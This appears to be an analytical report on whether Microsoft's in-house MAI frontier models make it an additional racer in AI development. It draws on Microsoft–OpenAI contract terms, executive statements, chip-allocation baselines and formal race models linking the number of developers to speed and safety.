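# Does Microsoft Building Its Own Frontier Models Add Another Competitor to the AI Race?

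## Microsoft's own models and what "another racer" would mean

Microsoft AI (MAI) is the division of Microsoft that trains the company's own models, which are also called MAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind and later the startup Inflection AI, has led Microsoft's AI division since March 2024. Until recently, Microsoft built most of its AI products on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Suleyman's stated aim is "self-sufficiency", meaning the ability to build leading models without depending on OpenAI or another supplier. This may add a competitor to the race to build the most capable AI, or it may only give Microsoft its own version of what other companies have already made. The answer depends on how good the MAI models become and on what Microsoft would otherwise have done with the same chips and people.

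Microsoft had close ties to the leading developers long before it competed with them. In June 2026, GeekWire put its total investment in OpenAI at $13 billion and its pledge to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at up to $5 billion. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI in autumn 2025, according to heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*. That stake has since shrunk but gained in value, as om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explained.

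Microsoft also sells computing power through Azure, its cloud service. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computers between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses them. Microsoft distributes other companies' models too. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said its catalogue had over 11,000 models, including its own MAI family and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and others.

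Microsoft's newest role is as a developer of its own models. In August 2025 the division began public testing of MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* introduced as its first foundation model "trained end-to-end". Microsoft's earlier language models had relied heavily on other companies' work. Its Phi models learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and MAI-DS-R1 was adapted from a model by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. By July 2026 MAI models had replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's in some features of Microsoft's apps, but the two suppliers' models still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) reported. That summer a senior Microsoft executive also told the company's engineers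 to use OpenAI's flagship model by default when writing code, in a memo described in The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*.

### What it takes to make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. A model that would have led the field a year ago may be well behind today, so a developer has to keep improving its models to stay at the frontier.

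Developers make such a model in stages, starting with pre-training, which usually takes the most computing power. The model reads an enormous body of text, cut into fragments called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, a program compares the predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the next predictions. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, books, academic papers and news, according to the documentation quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft’s new models give it a better moat*.

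Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions or work through long problems. Developers improve both abilities through further training, called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks that a program or a person can score, such as a mathematics problem or a software repair, and strengthen whatever led to high scores. They also try to remove unwanted behaviour at this stage. Suleyman compared post-training to sculpting in an interview with Albergotti (2025) for *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*.

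Few companies can do all this at the frontier, partly because it takes so many chips. A common rule of thumb puts training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) at six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 52 days. That covers one successful run, but not the earlier experiments, the post-training, or the chips needed to answer users' questions. Albergotti noted that Microsoft used roughly 15,000 H100s for MAI-1-preview, while xAI used more than 100,000 for its Grok model.

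Even companies with the money to buy chips have to wait for them. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in the quarter to September 2026, but its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, still told analysts that demand exceeded supply, as Herrera reported. Part of the shortage came from late delivery of capacity that Microsoft had ordered from other firms. A startup without a rich backer cannot afford to place such orders.

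Researchers are also scarce, because much of the skill lies in knowing which data to use and which experiments to skip, and people mostly learn this by training large models. Suleyman told Albergotti that the craft is increasingly about not wasting operations on text that teaches the model little. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) describes small teams that set goals they could clearly fail and test components of the system by removing them. A company can hire people who already work this way, as Microsoft did when it took on Suleyman and much of Inflection's staff, but another laboratory then has to do without them.

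### Signs of an additional racer

In this report, a developer counts as another racer if its presence makes the frontier advance sooner, makes rivals hurry or cut safety work, or adds a party that must agree to a limit on development. Any one of these is enough, and a developer can meet one without meeting the others.

**The frontier arrives sooner.** Some ability, such as completing a month-long software project without help, first appears in anyone's model earlier than it would have without MAI. Microsoft could cause this by getting there first, or by publishing a method that a leading laboratory then adopts. Nobody can observe when the ability would have appeared without MAI, but one can look for new abilities that MAI reached before everyone else and for MAI's methods in other developers' work. MAI could also delay the frontier if it draws chips or researchers away from the leader.

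**Rivals hurry or cut safety work.** This depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google believe about MAI, so it could happen even if MAI leads in nothing. A lab that expects to lose Microsoft's business might release its next model a month early by cutting a month of testing. Earlier releases and shorter test periods would be evidence of this only if something tied them to Microsoft, because the leading labs already press each other hard and most of the hurry would probably exist without MAI.

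**Limits need one more party's consent.** If governments or companies try to agree on a pause or a ceiling on training compute, every developer able to exceed the limit must accept it or be compelled to. If MAI becomes such a developer, that adds one more party, even if nothing has sped up. But a limit enforced through data centres would have needed Microsoft's cooperation anyway, so MAI would then change what Microsoft gives up by agreeing.

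The rival hypothesis is that MAI only replicates, meaning it reaches abilities other developers already have without changing when new abilities first appear. In the pure case, MAI saves Microsoft money and gives it bargaining power, and the rest of the field carries on as before. Replication rules out new abilities appearing earlier, but it does not by itself rule out the other two signs. A developer six months behind the leaders can still worry them. Such a developer also matters more during a pause, because if the leaders stop and it does not, it will be ahead half a year later.

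A programme that replicates existing models today can also race later. Catching up teaches a new team to train large models, and the same people and data centres can then attempt something new. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that when Microsoft announced a "superintelligence" team in November 2025, Suleyman expected it to need "a good year or two" before it produced frontier models. Seven months later, he promised a rapid increase in computing power over the following year. A finding that MAI trails the frontier in 2026 is therefore better evidence about its position that year than about its position in 2028. Suleyman's promise is not evidence that MAI will succeed, since plenty of companies have announced that they would catch up.

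### Compared with what?

All of this compares the actual world with a baseline in which the MAI programme doesn't exist. At least three baselines are plausible, and the answer differs between them.

In the *rental baseline*, Microsoft keeps buying models and rents OpenAI and Anthropic the chips that MAI would have used. This is plausible because both are already large customers. In the *funding baseline*, Microsoft still wants a supplier it can influence, so it funds another laboratory, as it once funded OpenAI. In the *ordinary-business baseline*, the chips and people go to cloud services and products, either running customers' software or answering requests in Copilot. This is also realistic, since Microsoft says that customers other than frontier model companies provided nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026. The laboratories matter somewhat more for chips than that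 figure suggests, because cloud revenue includes office software and other subscriptions that need far fewer chips.

A simple example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the leading laboratory trains its models on 100,000 chips, and Microsoft has another 10,000 to allocate, which it gives to MAI. The table compares this outcome with each baseline. It assumes that all 10,000 chips would go to the leader in the rental case and to a new laboratory in the funding case.

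| Baseline | Leader's chips: without MAI → with MAI | All chips training large models: without MAI → with MAI | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | 110,000 → 100,000 | 110,000 → 110,000 | One more |
| Funding | 100,000 → 100,000 | 110,000 → 110,000 | Unchanged |
| Ordinary business | 100,000 → 100,000 | 100,000 → 110,000 | One more |

Compared with the rental baseline, MAI slows the leader down. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a run that would have taken 100 days on 110,000 chips takes 110 days on 100,000. Unless MAI does something with its share that the leader would not have done, the frontier advances more slowly. But MAI is still one more developer whose consent a limit might need, so the same decision can look good on one sign and bad on another.

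Compared with the funding baseline, in which Microsoft funds a new laboratory, almost nothing changes, because one newcomer replaces another and uses the same chips. The remaining differences are between the two organisations, such as how careful they are or Microsoft's ability to put a model in front of Office users very quickly. If Microsoft had funded an existing laboratory instead of a new one, the case would look much more like the rental baseline.

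MAI adds to the computing power used for large models only when compared with the ordinary-business baseline, and in that comparison it looks most like an additional racer. Even then, 10,000 is an upper bound on the extra chips, because customers who cannot get chips from Microsoft may rent them from another cloud company, and some of those chips might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic. The extra chips also don't directly advance the frontier if MAI uses them to build abilities that others already have. The same is true in the rental case if the laboratory uses the chips to serve customers instead of training models, although the income from those customers can pay for training later.

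The baseline is probably a mixture. On an earnings call in January 2026, Hood said Microsoft allocates new AI chips first to the growing use of its own Copilot products, then to research and development, including the AI researchers it has been hiring, and finally to Azure's customers. Hood said Azure's growth figure would have been "over 40" if the service had received all the chips from the previous two quarters. So using chips for research does partly reduce the number available to rent. But Azure serves both AI laboratories and ordinary companies, and Hood did not say which of them would have received the chips. Hood also said that contracts with some of the largest customers cover a chip's entire working life. MAI is therefore competing more for new chips than for those OpenAI already rents.

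Researchers should be counted the same way as chips. If MAI hires someone from a leading laboratory, that laboratory loses a researcher, whereas hiring someone who would otherwise have worked on search advertising adds a researcher to the field.

### The case for each view

Those who see Microsoft as another racer can point first to its size. It took in more than $331 billion in its last fiscal year, owns data centres and sells to most large companies, so it can afford to stay behind for years and keep trying. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Suleyman said the team's culture should focus on "developing the absolute frontier", though he rejected talk of a race to human-level AI. Ali Farhadi, who heads the team, was more willing to call it a race, and wrote on joining that Microsoft had "all the pieces to win in this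 AI race" (GeekWire, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). On this view, MAI's early models trail the leaders because a new entrant's usually do. I think the strongest point, which needs no claim about speed, is that a self-sufficient Microsoft could carry on without its suppliers. A Microsoft that buys its models can go no faster than its suppliers, and its products would have to wait if they paused.

The case for replication is that Microsoft already sells the best models OpenAI and Anthropic release and owns shares in both companies, so it gains little by beating them to a new ability. It gains more by no longer paying their prices for routine work. Farhadi told GeekWire that the next contests in AI would be about cost, reliability, specialization and deployment at scale, more than about larger models that win on benchmarks. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*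 (2026) likewise advertised a coding model with nearly the quality of its rivals' at a much lower price. A cheaper substitute for an existing model pays for itself quickly, while an attempt to pass the leaders might never do so and would occupy chips that Microsoft could otherwise rent to customers waiting for Azure.

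## What Microsoft's contracts allowed and what its leaders said they wanted

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing the most advanced kind of AI on its own. The two companies then removed that restriction, and they loosened their ties further in April 2026. Over the same period, Suleyman went from recommending models a few months behind the frontier to promising models at the frontier. Microsoft may have wanted to compete all along and been held back by the contract. Or it may mainly want insurance and bargaining power against a supplier it does not control, which it could get without matching the best models.

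### The agreements with OpenAI

Under the old restrictions, Microsoft could not develop its own artificial general intelligence (AGI) until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by The Decoder, a technology news site. AGI means AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Goldman and Kahn reported that the restrictions also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, but they did not give the figure. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

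The old contract also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until 2030, and a clause could reduce those rights sooner if OpenAI reached AGI. The Decoder reported that Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and extend its rights.

Microsoft still trained large models under these terms. Soon after Suleyman arrived in 2024, *Meet MAI-1* reported that the company was training a model big enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft began publicly testing MAI-1-preview in August 2025, two months before the contract changed. So the ceiling either left room for a model of competitive size or mattered less in 2024 than Suleyman later suggested. But a fixed ceiling would have constrained Microsoft more each year as other companies' training runs grew.

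On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI published the main terms of a new agreement in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could now pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". It held about 27% of OpenAI's reorganised business, a stake the companies valued at $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5%. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

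The agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that OpenAI makes after reaching AGI. These rights cover the models' architecture and their weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods it uses to develop models, lasts only until 2030 or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The research right also covers models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, so Microsoft could lose its claim to OpenAI's best models well before 2032 if OpenAI stopped releasing them.

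One limit on computing power remained in a narrower form. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, the models must stay under a compute threshold. The companies said only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. This limit could start to matter fairly soon. In his June 2026 launch post, Suleyman expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years, or about tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach a threshold of ten times the October 2025 level after one year, and one of a hundred times that level after two.

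Microsoft can avoid the limit by building models without OpenAI's property, which gives it a contractual reason to train from scratch, apart from any wish for independence. In a June 2026 interview with Semafor, Suleyman ruled out distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The published terms do not define what counts as using OpenAI's property, so it is unclear how much Microsoft's researchers may learn from OpenAI's models before the limit applies.

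OpenAI announced new funding and new partners in February 2026, and Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms still held. Willison, who has compiled a history of the AGI clause, quotes a passage in which the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed.

The terms changed on 27 April, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear on Azure first. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

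OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Quartz (2026) reported that a source told CNBC the rate is 20%. Particle News, a news aggregator, put the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue. It also estimated Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 26.79%, worth about $228 billion at OpenAI's February valuation. Microsoft therefore profits when OpenAI does well, which complicates any wish to beat it.

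| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Forbidden, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed | No change announced |
| Ceiling on training compute | Applied to Microsoft's own models | Applies only to AGI efforts that use OpenAI's property | No change announced |
| Rights to OpenAI's models | To 2030, with an AGI clause | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
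| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap, whether or not AGI arrives |

The April amendment made Microsoft's licence less valuable for attracting customers, because Amazon and others could now offer the same models. That gives Microsoft another reason to own models that only it controls. But the amendment cannot explain why Microsoft set up its superintelligence team, which Suleyman had announced more than five months earlier.

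### From "a very tight second" to "the absolute frontier"

In an April 2025 interview with CNBC, Suleyman argued against trying to lead and described a strategy of staying three to six months behind, which he called playing "a very tight second" (NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, 2025). He said that waiting would make it cheaper to build models for particular uses, while developing the world's best model first would be very expensive and would duplicate work unnecessarily.

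Yet Suleyman also called it "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to become self-sufficient in the long term, over five or ten years. At this point, then, self-sufficiency meant that Microsoft could make its own models if it had to, even if they were somewhat behind the frontier. Microsoft already had reason to be wary of its supplier, OpenAI, which it had added to its official list of competitors in July 2024.

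After the October agreement, Suleyman set a more ambitious goal. Dataconomy (2025) quoted him as saying that Microsoft had to "train frontier models of all scales with our own data and compute", and contrasted this with the company's earlier strategy. The new superintelligence team would focus on "the absolute frontier", although Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the company would need several years to be fully on that path. He rejected talk of a race but agreed with David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, that American companies should accelerate. "We should be going as fast as possible," he said, so long as the technology did no harm.

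Suleyman has given two accounts of when Microsoft decided to pursue AI self-sufficiency. Early in 2026, he told the Financial Times that three or four months earlier Microsoft had renegotiated its partnership with OpenAI and "also decided" to deliver "true AI self-sufficiency" (quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI*). In June, he told The Verge's Decoder podcast that the company had decided in early 2025 and that the decision shaped the negotiations (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*).

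Microsoft may have negotiated the contract to gain freedom it already intended to use, or the new freedom may have encouraged a larger ambition. Suleyman gave the first account some support in November 2025, when he told Goldman and Kahn that the self-sufficiency effort had been under way for about a year. Both accounts could also be true, if Microsoft decided early in 2025 to seek independence and only later that year to aim for the frontier. That would fit the April 2025 interview, in which Suleyman wanted independence but not the lead.

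After the restrictions ended, Suleyman wanted Microsoft to reach the frontier but still praised second place. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), an interview published in early April 2026, quoted him as saying "We must deliver the absolute frontier", with the aim of reaching the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027. An interview published a day later, *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026), quoted him on the "enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". He said Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models in its products and its own development work.

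The two statements are compatible if Microsoft intends to trail only until it can reach the frontier. But Suleyman could have said that Microsoft would catch up without praising being behind. Albergotti heard some "cope" in the remark and thought that Suleyman surely wanted to lead. Alternatively, the advantage may be real, because preview access lets Microsoft see what works before it uses its own computing power. Microsoft would lose some of that benefit by moving ahead.

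By June, when Microsoft launched seven models at its Build conference, Suleyman wanted MAI to become "one of the top four labs in the world", alongside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He added, "We are not one of them at the moment", according to techyes' *Microsoft build ai agents openai competition* (2026), a copy of The Verge's report. The keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), presented a further thousandfold increase in computing power as the way to more capable AI.

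Suleyman explained the reasons most fully to Decoder, saying that Microsoft could not remain "structurally dependent on a third party" forever for what he expected to become the most valuable technology of all time. The host cited a message from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that had come out in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. As the host explained it, Nadella feared that OpenAI would own the platform and collect the profits while Microsoft became a replaceable supplier. Suleyman replied that partnerships of this kind do not last forever.

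Cost was another reason. Suleyman said Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was 30% cheaper than Nvidia's GB200 inside the company's data centres. Designing MAI-Thinking-1 for the chip had also increased the work done per watt by a factor of 1.4, and he said gains like these justified the investment. He told Semafor that Microsoft could become the cheapest supplier at the frontier. But he said in the Decoder interview that OpenAI still made the best models in the world and that they powered most of what Microsoft did.

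Farhadi, who heads the superintelligence team, put more weight on cost and customers than on AGI. Asked about AGI in an August 2026 interview with GeekWire, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He described a shift from an era of "Frontier Labs" to one of "Frontier Ecosystems", in which companies combine models with their customers' data and ways of working. He called it a "no-brainer" to match or exceed the quality of an existing model at a fraction of the cost. His team was building general and specialised models, including a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic.

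This is odd from the head of a superintelligence team. It suggests that the team's leaders define success differently. It does not show that Microsoft had given up on leading models, because Farhadi still made high-quality general models a priority and GeekWire described the team as almost entirely focused on frontier-level work.

Microsoft continued to stress both quality and efficiency in autumn 2026. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Suleyman told staff in October that Microsoft had built a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. In November, Microsoft AI announced that its mission was to build "the very best models in the world" and promoted a coding model as offering 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. These statements don't establish whether Microsoft's models have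 met the frontier aim, which depends on how they perform.

### A rival held back, or a customer with insurance

Microsoft's plans grew soon after October 2025, as one would expect if the old contract had been holding it back. Suleyman announced the superintelligence team nine days after the new terms appeared, and Gizmodo recounted that he later told the news site VentureBeat that Microsoft had been "sort of set free". The 2027 target and the wish to join the top laboratories also fit this reading, because a customer seeking only a fallback supplier would not need to announce either.

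Suleyman's April 2025 case for staying behind is weak evidence of what Microsoft wanted. He could hardly have announced a plan to build AGI while a contract forbade it, so he may have been presenting a restriction as a strategy. But the reasons he gave were about money and duplicated work, and both problems remained after the contract changed. His remarks to Albergotti a year later are harder to dismiss, because Microsoft was by then free to aim for the lead.

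On the insurance reading, Microsoft is building its own models because relying on one supplier is risky. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, which showed Microsoft how quickly its most important AI partner could become unstable. On Decoder, Suleyman first said that this crisis had triggered Microsoft's change of direction, then that the change had begun well before it. A supplier can also raise its prices, sell to Microsoft's competitors or build products that compete with Microsoft's own. A licence to 2032 protects Microsoft against some of this, but not against OpenAI falling behind or against having no replacement in 2033.

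Microsoft's own models would also help it bargain with suppliers, even if it rarely used them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier's model is worth $10 billion a year to Microsoft, while Microsoft's own model is worth $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. Microsoft would pay the supplier at most $7 billion, because at any higher price it would do better using its own model and keeping the $3 billion difference. If Microsoft improved its model until it was worth $8 billion, still less than the supplier's, using it would leave $7 billion, and the most Microsoft would pay the supplier would fall to $3 billion. That is $4 billion less than before, not counting the cost of training.

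The example also shows that the standard for "good enough" rises as the supplier's models improve. If the supplier's next model is worth $20 billion and Microsoft's stays where it was, Microsoft would again pay a great deal, up to $13 billion. To keep its bargaining power, Microsoft has to improve its models roughly as fast as the supplier does. A company that wants only insurance may therefore hire researchers and train larger models every year, much as a company that wants to win would. But once it has nearly caught up, it can settle for keeping pace, while a company that wants to win has reason to spend more to move ahead.

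Several statements suggest that Microsoft wanted its own models more as insurance than as a bid for the lead. These are the praise for a close second place, the refusal to depend structurally on a third party, Farhadi's emphasis on cost and the November sales pitch. Microsoft's use of MAI models for some features in its apps, while it kept buying from OpenAI and Anthropic, also fits this reading better. Other evidence fits both readings. For instance, training without distillation makes sense both for a competitor that wants to develop new methods and for a customer that wants a fallback free of its supplier's property.

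Insurance better explains why Microsoft began the programme, because Suleyman called self-sufficiency essential while he was still arguing against building the best model first. The new contract helps explain why Microsoft's ambition then grew so quickly. After October 2025, its leaders said they intended to compete at the frontier, but they placed that goal in the future and kept selling the models on price. The record does not support the claim that Microsoft had always wanted to lead and was held back only by the contract.

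More interviews would not remove the limits of this evidence. The agreements show what Microsoft is allowed to do, but the public versions are summaries that omit the compute thresholds and many other details. The statements show what Microsoft's leaders wanted particular people to believe. Promising frontier models helps Suleyman recruit researchers and reassure his staff, promising low prices helps Microsoft sell to customers whose AI bills are rising, and investors have reason to want both.

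According to a Chinese account of the October staff meeting, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), Suleyman said Microsoft had confidentially compared its model with OpenAI's, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. He had a reason to say this even in private, since he was telling his own division that its work had paid off. But he was also disparaging a company in which Microsoft owned a stake worth more than $100 billion, so the remark could have hurt Microsoft too.

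Being allowed to build frontier models, or wanting to, doesn't make new abilities appear sooner, although an announcement alone could make a rival hurry. Suleyman told Decoder that OpenAI was "very understanding and supportive" of Microsoft's wish to pursue its own agenda, but OpenAI's conduct would be better evidence of how it reacted.

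## What formal models say about one more competitor

Economists and AI researchers use formal models to study how AI developers would respond to a new competitor. In these models, each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work, based on what it expects the others to do. In most of them, one more competitor makes the race faster, more dangerous or both. But most also assume that the newcomer resembles the developers already racing, whereas Microsoft trails the leaders, owns part of OpenAI and rents chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

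### Why one more team can make the others less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

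A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more capability matters compared with carelessness. This is because giving up all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, which counts for less when capabilities range up to 8 than when they range up to 4.

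Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all face the same choice and choose the same safety level.

To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to the team than letting a rival win, because it can expect s from its own AI and s(1 − e) from the rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss:

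s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full answer is min(1, μ/(e·n)), which matches the paper. The number of teams affects only the loss. A team with many rivals will probably not win, so it loses less on average by making its own AI less safe.

With μ = 4 and e = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 4/5, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. A sixth team lowers safety to 4/6 and raises the risk to 33%. With μ = 8, the formula gives more than 1 for five or six teams, so everyone takes full precautions and the risk stays at zero. Risk would first appear with a ninth team. The effect of one more competitor therefore depends on how far a laboratory can get ahead by cutting corners, which is hard to measure from outside.

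If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(e·n − e + 1), capped at 1, where c is its capability, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Less capable teams therefore take more risks.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second-best. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so it can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning this way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up.

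The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1:

| What teams know | μ = 4: five teams → six | μ = 8: five teams → six |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Only their own | 33% → 43% | 1.6% → 2.5% |
| Everyone's | 45% → 50% | 27% → 31% |

More teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. But at e = 1, a sixth team lowers the risk only if μ is above about 12.8, where the risk is already below 0.2%.

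The table assumes that the sixth team is as likely as any other to be the best, which isn't true of a newcomer known to be behind. Suppose everyone's capability is public, e = 1, and the two best teams have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.4. The leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. A newcomer at 2.0 doesn't change the risk, because the gap between the top two teams stays the same. A newcomer at 2.8 shrinks the gap to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80%. A newcomer at 4.0 leads by 1.0, which is enough for it to choose complete safety. On this reasoning, Microsoft would have no effect while it was clearly third or lower, and would have the most effect when it came close to the leader.

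Real laboratories know their own capability but only part of their rivals', because they can test the models rivals release but not the ones rivals keep for internal use. OpenAI or Google might therefore worry about MAI either more or less than its released models justify.

### Whether discovery comes sooner

Armstrong and colleagues modelled how careful the winner is, but not when it wins. Economists have studied the timing of research races since the 1970s. In *Market structure and innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that identical firms each invest in a discovery whose date is partly random. A firm that invests more finishes sooner on average, and the first to finish takes the prize.

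In Loury's version, each firm pays the whole cost at the start. Another rival lowers a firm's chance of winning but not its cost, so each firm invests less. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 version, firms pay as they go and stop when one succeeds. With more rivals, a firm that hasn't yet won expects to gain less from staying in the race, because a rival may soon win. That gives it more reason to try to win now, so each firm spends more per year.

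Adding a competitor brings discovery sooner in both versions. In Loury's, going from five firms to six cuts each firm's investment by 13%, but the expected wait still falls by 11% because the six smaller efforts add up to more than the five larger ones. In Lee and Wilde's, each firm's yearly spending rises by 5% and the expected wait falls by 19%. These figures apply when a firm's success rate grows with the square root of its spending and firms value future money as much as present money. Much of the firms' work is duplicated, since five of the six spend money on a discovery that another firm makes first.

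AI development has features of both versions. Long contracts for chips commit a company to spending in advance, but it can stop paying for electricity and staff if it gives up. Lee and Wilde's version fits Microsoft better than it fits a startup with the same number of chips, because Microsoft could rent its chips to Azure customers if it gave up.

A simpler example shows why it matters where a newcomer gets its resources. Suppose five laboratories are independently trying to develop a new ability, each with a success rate of 0.2 a year. Their combined rate is 1 a year, so the expected wait for the first success is one year. An independent sixth laboratory with a rate of 0.1 raises the combined rate to 1.1 and shortens the expected wait to 1/1.1 years, or by about 33 days.

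If the sixth laboratory instead gets its 0.1 by taking chips and researchers from the other five, the total stays at 1 and the wait doesn't change. But a new team might use those resources less well. If the five lose 0.15 and the sixth gains only 0.1, discovery comes about 19 days later.

The saving of 33 days also applies only if the sixth laboratory attempts something new instead of replicating existing models. Even then, its chance of being first is only 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

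A newcomer can also change how rivals use the resources they keep. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it towards speed, which also makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Microsoft could therefore speed up frontier progress even in the rental baseline, where its chips would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, if the shift towards speed outweighed any progress lost because Microsoft used the chips less well.

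Some firms in this model keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning could keep Microsoft in the race even if its leaders came to think racing was a mistake.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each additional laboratory has its own chips, as in the ordinary-business baseline. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but each laboratory counts only its own losses from a catastrophe and may lose a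 commercial prize to a faster rival. Adding a laboratory strengthens both reasons to go faster.

In Gan's calculations, two laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and take about 28 months. Three spend 50% and take 18 months, and four spend 95% and take under 15 months. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan based these figures on an assumed 75% risk for three laboratories at full speed, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast the risk.

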